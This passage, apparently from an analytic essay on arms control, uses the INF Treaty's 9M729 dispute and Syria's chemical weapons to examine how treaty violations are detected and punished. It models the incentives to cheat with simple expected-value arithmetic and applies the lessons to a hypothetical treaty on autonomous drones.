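The INF Treaty ended because the United States concluded that Russia had cheated with a cruise missile called the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the treaty's ban, from a fixed launcher. The treaty permitted such tests for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test could pass as legal, but by his account Russia used the two together to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

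An army could split its drone tests in the same way. It could test the recognition software on drones that wait for an order, and practise flying without a radio on drones that go to preset coordinates. An observer who saw only one series of tests would have no proof of a violation.

According to the United States, the missile tests began in 2008. It publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia deployed the missile by 2017. The treaty's inspections couldn't help because the right to conduct them had expired in 2001. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and put one on display in January 2019. American officials did not attend, because a missile's range can't be determined by looking at it. Russia made its own accusations, including that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile.

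Washington never published its full evidence, so the public can't settle the matter. But all NATO members endorsed the finding in December 2018, and the Dutch government said its own intelligence supported it. Some of those governments badly wanted to save the treaty, which makes their agreement more convincing.

The United States was slow to penalize Russia. In December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the 9M729 missile. In February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty, which ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range the treaty had banned. Withdrawal let it build such weapons again, but also freed Russia from a ban that Russia had apparently been breaking, so Russia could produce the 9M729 openly. Withdrawal could punish Russia only to the extent that new American missiles worried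 Moscow.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people (more than 1,400 by the American estimate). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014. By then the government had already begun dropping chlorine on its opponents.

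A joint team from the UN and the convention's inspectorate found the Syrian air force responsible for several chlorine attacks, and the Syrian government responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Russia disputed the findings and vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Earlier in 2017, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks. The convention's members voted in 2018 to let the inspectorate name those responsible by itself, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote in the organisation. They had never imposed such a penalty before, but it probably mattered little to President Assad.

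Individual governments did more. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in 2018 it bombed three sites with Britain and France after another on the town of Douma. The Security Council hadn't authorized either strike, and many lawyers considered them illegal. The first strike evidently didn't prevent the attack on Douma. Reports of large chemical attacks became rare after the second, but Assad's forces had also recaptured most of the territory they were fighting for, so the bombing may not have been the reason.

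French judges could not validly order Assad's arrest until he had lost the war. They issued a warrant for him in 2023, but France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he had been president at the time. Rebels had overthrown him in December 2024, so judges were able to issue a new warrant. They did, but he was in Russia.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

In both cases other governments believed they knew who had broken the rules, and the harder part was acting on it. By contrast, for years no outsider could prove that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed, and better inspection could have helped. In Syria the inspectors' reports persuaded most governments, but a Russian veto blocked action.

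The invented numbers used earlier to illustrate Coe and Vaynman's model can show how the two failures combine. In that example, a state gained 10 from an undetected violation and lost 15 from a detected one, which assumed that other states always punish what they detect. Suppose instead that they detect a violation with probability *p* and punish a detected violation with probability *q*, and that an unpunished violator keeps the 10 even when detected. The expected gain from cheating is then 10 − 25*pq*, which falls to zero when *pq* reaches 0.4. If states punish half of the violations they detect, inspectors have to catch 80% of violations instead of 40%. If states punish fewer than 40% of them, cheating has a positive expected gain even with perfect inspection.

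Doubt about the evidence also gives governments an excuse not to act, so the problem of proof can't be entirely separated from the problem of willingness to act. Russia questioned the investigators' methods at Khan Shaykhun and offered other explanations for the sarin. It could more easily dispute a claim that a drone had attacked without a human order. A sealed record from a glass box showing no such order would leave less room for argument, but any state with a veto could still use it.

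### The sceptics and the value of a broken treaty

Some American analysts think their country is bound to lose from arms control. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) argues that the United States follows treaties to the letter, and even avoids programmes that would offend their "spirit", while adversaries ignore the rules that become inconvenient and use the rest to hold America back. One reason, according to a foreword by Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute, is that governments that value the negotiating process for its own sake are reluctant to call out a violation, since doing so might end the process.

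The United States obeyed the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. But democracies don't always keep agreements that their opponents break. The United States abandoned the rules restricting submarine warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor, and five European democracies left the landmine treaty once they feared a Russian invasion. Democracies are perhaps slow to act rather than unable to, partly because they have to persuade their allies.

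A treaty can greatly reduce a threat even if it is later violated, but sceptics also tend to judge treaties by how they ended. The INF Treaty led the two sides to destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. By press accounts, Russia had deployed roughly a hundred 9M729s when the treaty collapsed. Western Europe was much better off facing a hundred than nearly two thousand, and for most of the time in between it faced none. In the Syrian case, 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country before Islamic State could capture any of them. Assad kept or rebuilt enough to kill people, which was a terrible failure, but he would have had far more without the treaty.

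Whether a treaty that can be broken is worth having depends heavily on how fast its members respond to violations. Suppose a country gains 5 units a year while its rival complies and loses 20 for each year the rival's cheating goes unanswered. The rival has a 10% chance of cheating in any year. If the country responds within a year, the treaty is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5 units a year on average. If it takes five years, as the United States did over Russia's 9M729 missile, the loss from a violation rises to 100 and the average falls to −5.5.

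For drones, five years would not work, because an army could convert its whole fleet in days. But rivals that had kept tested software in reserve could respond just as quickly, without first rebuilding factories. A treaty could let members keep this software under seal at headquarters and open it when an agreed panel, or a majority of members, found a violation. Members would give up less by joining, and each would know that the others could be ready within a week.
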